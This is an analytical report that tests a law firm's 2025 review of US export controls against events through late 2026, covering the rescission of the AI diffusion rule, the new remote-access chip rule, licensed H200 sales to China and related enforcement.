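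The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 12 decision, found that Commerce had published two versions of its press release, a webpage that described the rescission as "announced" and a PDF that described it as only "initiated." Commerce told GAO that "initiated" was correct and that the rule would remain in the regulations until the department completed the formal process.

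GAO found that Congress had nothing to review yet on the rescission, because it was still only a plan. But the order not to enforce the rule had already suspended license and reporting duties for everyone, so GAO concluded that the order was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

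Based on the decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. The risk of prosecution was probably small, though not zero, for companies that had relied on an official announcement.

The diffusion rule's unclear status also caused trouble for older rules. Since 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule had rewritten the surrounding provisions, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" about which parts remained valid. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*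 (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's chips without licenses during an 18-month gap, although Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

### What replaced the rule

The first attempt to replace the rule failed soon after the edition covering 2025 appeared. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 3DTested, citing Reuters, reported that the draft would have tied chip exports to investments by foreign companies. A US official called it an early draft, not settled policy.

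The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule, like the diffusion rule, is an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, the ACM exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. US law can therefore still cover a foreign-made chip wherever it goes, although a sale does not always need a license.

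The new rule also restricts remote access to chips. For years BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion. Now a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Group D:5 or Macau. Data centers already providing that much have 90 days to get a license. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

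### Testing the forecast for a replacement

In its 2025 update, Gibson Dunn predicted that any replacement would probably keep four parts of the old rule: better treatment for trusted countries, some form of approval for data centers, stricter customer checks and reporting, and controls on certain proprietary models. It noted that many of these had already appeared in the administration's partial lifting of controls on the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China.

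The diffusion rule required a license everywhere and made exceptions for favored countries. The November rule applies its country-based requirement only to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to five others that BIS considers likely routes for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Poland, which the diffusion rule left outside the favored group, is not on the list. In the five added countries, American-owned companies are exempt if the seller files reports, so a company's nationality still matters, as it did for universal approval.

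The forecast of data center approvals has not come true so far. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, lists the data center program among the provisions that BIS deleted, along with AIA and LPP. The exemption for American-owned companies serves some of the same purpose, but it involves no advance vetting of a data center's security. The Gulf deals lend the forecast limited support. Gibson Dunn reports that the government conditionally approved more chip exports to the Emirates, but gives neither the quantities nor the conditions, so readers cannot tell how closely the terms resembled those of the old program.

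Gibson Dunn was right that data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must now investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. BIS also gave foundries fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls.

Gibson Dunn correctly expected the government to keep some control over proprietary models, but it expected a published framework that companies could plan around. In the November rule, BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights, without replacing it. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the government's wider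 approach to new models as licensing in practice.

The American AI Exports Program is weaker evidence for the forecast, because it is meant to promote exports, not to determine who needs a license. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and the program followed in October. Gibson Dunn called its details "scant". The administration has since added other help, including a Tech Corps that would send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers abroad over five years, according to MeriTalk.

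## What did the edition for 2025 say about chip exports to China, and has it held up?

In the edition for 2025, Gibson Dunn argues that the second Trump administration increasingly uses export controls as leverage in trade talks. The firm writes that officials under President Biden and in Trump's first term generally treated the controls, especially those on chips, as specialized national security tools. This matters to exporters because a government that uses controls as leverage can give them up in a deal within weeks, even if the security risk behind them hasn't changed.

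### The evidence for the leverage claim

Chip design software is the clearest example. In May 2025 BIS reportedly sent letters telling three major software companies that they now needed licenses to export it to China. BIS dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the change to China's agreement to loosen its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Lutnick's statement is strong evidence of a trade, since his department runs the controls, but it doesn't establish why BIS sent the letters.

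The firm's second example is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on September 29, 2025, to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. By some measures, it brought another 20,000 Chinese companies under restrictions. The rule adds listed owners' stakes together, so if two listed companies own 30 and 25 percent of a factory, the factory is covered, and the stricter of the two owners' license terms applies. BIS wanted to end what the firm calls a "whack-a-mole" problem, in which listed companies set up new affiliates to get around the controls. Although the rule had a real security purpose, BIS suspended it for a year six weeks later, as part of a wider truce that the United States and China concluded around a summit in South Korea.

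Gibson Dunn also applies the claim to American companies. Chipmakers reportedly made economic concessions to the US government so they could resume some sales to China, but the firm doesn't name the companies or specify the concessions in this passage.

The edition for 2025 overstates the contrast with Trump's first term. In 2018, during trade talks with China, Trump intervened to lift a ban that had cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American parts.

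### The January 2026 relief

The edition mentions the new policy on chip sales briefly and refers readers to a client alert. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the policy, which took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

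BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the makers' published figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just meets the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so applications to sell it in China still face a presumption of denial.

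An applicant must also meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers;
- the computing power sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product since its launch;
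- no military or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely;
- the applicant lists any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran;
- an independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment in the United States.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

The relief covers only chips that leave from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the government charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. The testing requirement has a security purpose, but it also brings the chips into the country, where the government can collect the tariff.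 This is some of the best support for the firm's claim about leverage over American companies, although the edition's chapter on export controls doesn't make the connection.

The relief also excludes Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Beijing company's application for H200s can be considered on its merits, but an application for its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

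### Tighter controls in the same year

Gibson Dunn also reports several moves in the other direction. On May 13, 2025, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from dealing in an item covered by the EAR if they know that someone has broken the rules in connection with it or is about to. BIS reasoned that Chinese chips powerful enough to meet the 3A090 thresholds had probably been designed or made with American technology, without the necessary license. Under that reasoning, a German company that buys servers containing such chips takes a legal risk, even if nothing in the deal passes through the United States. The firm notes that the prohibition can also cover services and financing.

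Later in 2025 BIS revoked the validated end user status, a form of advance approval, of several foreign-owned chip plants in China. The revocations took effect around December 31, but the government reportedly granted temporary licenses shortly before then. The plants could keep receiving equipment as long as Washington renewed the licenses. The firm treats this as tightening, softened to limit the economic and diplomatic damage. The change could equally support the leverage claim, because Washington can bargain over each renewal.

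In November 2025 the Justice Department also announced charges against four people for allegedly sending about 800 advanced graphics processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand over two years. In December it announced that it had broken up a separate smuggling network. At about the same time, news came out that the administration would allow some advanced chip sales to China.

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design software, received the largest penalty of the year. Over more than five years, its Chinese subsidiary sold more than $45 million worth of controlled technology to a university on the Entity List. BIS found that employees had reason to know who the customer was. Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which brought its total penalties to more than $140 million.

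The firm concludes that BIS kept up "robust" enforcement in 2025. BIS's eight settlements that year totaled about $104 million, but a single case accounted for all but about $9 million of that, so the total is weak evidence of a general trend.

### A cloud provider with a Chinese customer

The edition for 2025 reported that US export rules sometimes cover renting out chips. In a policy statement of May 2025, BIS said that a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will be used to train AI models for users involved in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction who are from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Americans who support such training may need a license too. If an AI developer in Shanghai had asked an American cloud company in February 2026 to rent it 500 H100s in a Malaysian data center, the company's lawyer would therefore have had to find out who owned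 the developer, what it planned to train and for whom.

The passage leaves several questions open. The license requirement applies to exporting or transferring chips, and these chips are already in Malaysia, so it's unclear whether taking on a new customer counts. The statement concerns training, so it's also unclear whether it covers a customer who only wants to run a finished model. The edition mentions BIS's list of warning signs but doesn't give any of them. A lawyer might infer that renting to an ordinary commercial developer was legal, but the firm doesn't draw that conclusion, and it notes that neither enforcement cases nor further guidance had clarified the limits.

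Section 744.24 of the EAR is now the text to read next. BIS's November 2026 rule added a threshold there of 12 million TPP for data centers serving customers from China, other embargoed countries or Macau. The Shanghai developer's 500 H100s come to about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. But the threshold applies to all such customers combined, so a second Chinese company renting 300 more H100s would bring the total to about 12.6 million.

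Morrison Foerster adds that data centers count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting the customers between two linked sites would therefore not help. The firm also explains that the rule covers a later change of use, even by someone who had no part in the original export, which largely answers the question about chips already in Malaysia.

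The 90-day period for data centers already above the threshold ends on February 17, 2027. Customers below the threshold may still fall under the policy on military-intelligence and weapons users, which, as the edition describes it, has no minimum amount of computing power.

Older contracts also need attention. BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the November rule about whether earlier deployments serving Chinese companies were legal.

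Gibson Dunn had identified cloud computing as a likely target. The edition mentions two unfinished proposals, one to restrict support for foreign military and intelligence users and another to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. BIS instead targeted cloud computing through the license for the chips.

### Staff losses and slow licenses

Many longtime officials left BIS in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn, and the agency produced fewer new rules. It also stopped accepting or processing license applications for a time during a review that Trump had ordered. Processing times reached their highest level in more than 30 years. The firm gives neither the number of departures nor the average wait. It suggests that the upheaval gives companies a chance to argue for new approaches.

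The January relief added to the workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems far too low for a filing that must document factory capacity, customer screening and physical security. Congress raised BIS's budget for 2026 by 23 percent, or about $44 million, but most of the increase was for enforcement staff.

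Another sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has lost influence is its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The edition describes BIS as short of experienced people, but the firm didn't predict that other parts of the government would write the agency's rules.

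### Chip sales in 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped the shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne.

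Beijing had already held back much of the trade by restricting imports of the H200, because it wants to depend less on American technology. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, but around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the stored chips had already reached China.

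Gibson Dunn's phrase "partial resumption of sales" was accurate, but the edition says little about China's side. Allowing chip sales gives the United States less leverage in a negotiation if the Chinese government doesn't want its companies to buy the chips.

The administration defends the sales partly on security grounds. BIS wrote in the January rule that the change was needed to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and it presents the supply conditions and the 50 percent cap as ways to keep China from overtaking American capacity. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the sales as Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia stood to earn billions from that market, but China's limits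 on imports lend the argument some support, since they suggest that Beijing sees a danger in relying on American chips.

Critics object to the sales because they want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead in AI. At full rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do it in about one day. The diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model trained with that many operations. Actual training is slower, but these are still large amounts of computing power, far more than the 800 processors in the smuggling case of November 2025 could provide. The 50 percent cap does little to address this concern, because it rises with American sales. But most of the chips had not reached mainland buyers by November, so the sales had added less to China's computing power than critics feared.

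### The November rule and the Trump-Xi talks

The leverage claim is hard to test, because an observer can read any loosening as a concession and any tightening as pressure. The November rule is a difficult case for it, because a government that saw chip controls mainly as something to trade might have held the rule back until it got something in return. BIS released the rule in the same month that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

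Domestic politics offers another explanation. Huang had resigned days earlier, amid allegations of an affair with the head of a company under investigation over smuggled Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The rule had been planned for some time, though. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes it as long awaited and suggests that it could help the department answer its critics.

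After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. It is unclear whether they also bargained over chips. The rule on remote access stayed in force. Its main parts add no controls on chipmaking equipment, so the rule gives no reason to correct the edition's statement that most such equipment still faces significant licensing constraints.

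The Affiliates Rule fits the leverage claim much better. Gibson Dunn warned that the rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless the government acted, and advised companies to use the suspension to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. The notice's background section gives no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects it to the trade truce. The firm's advice to prepare still applies, and the new deadline is only two months later.
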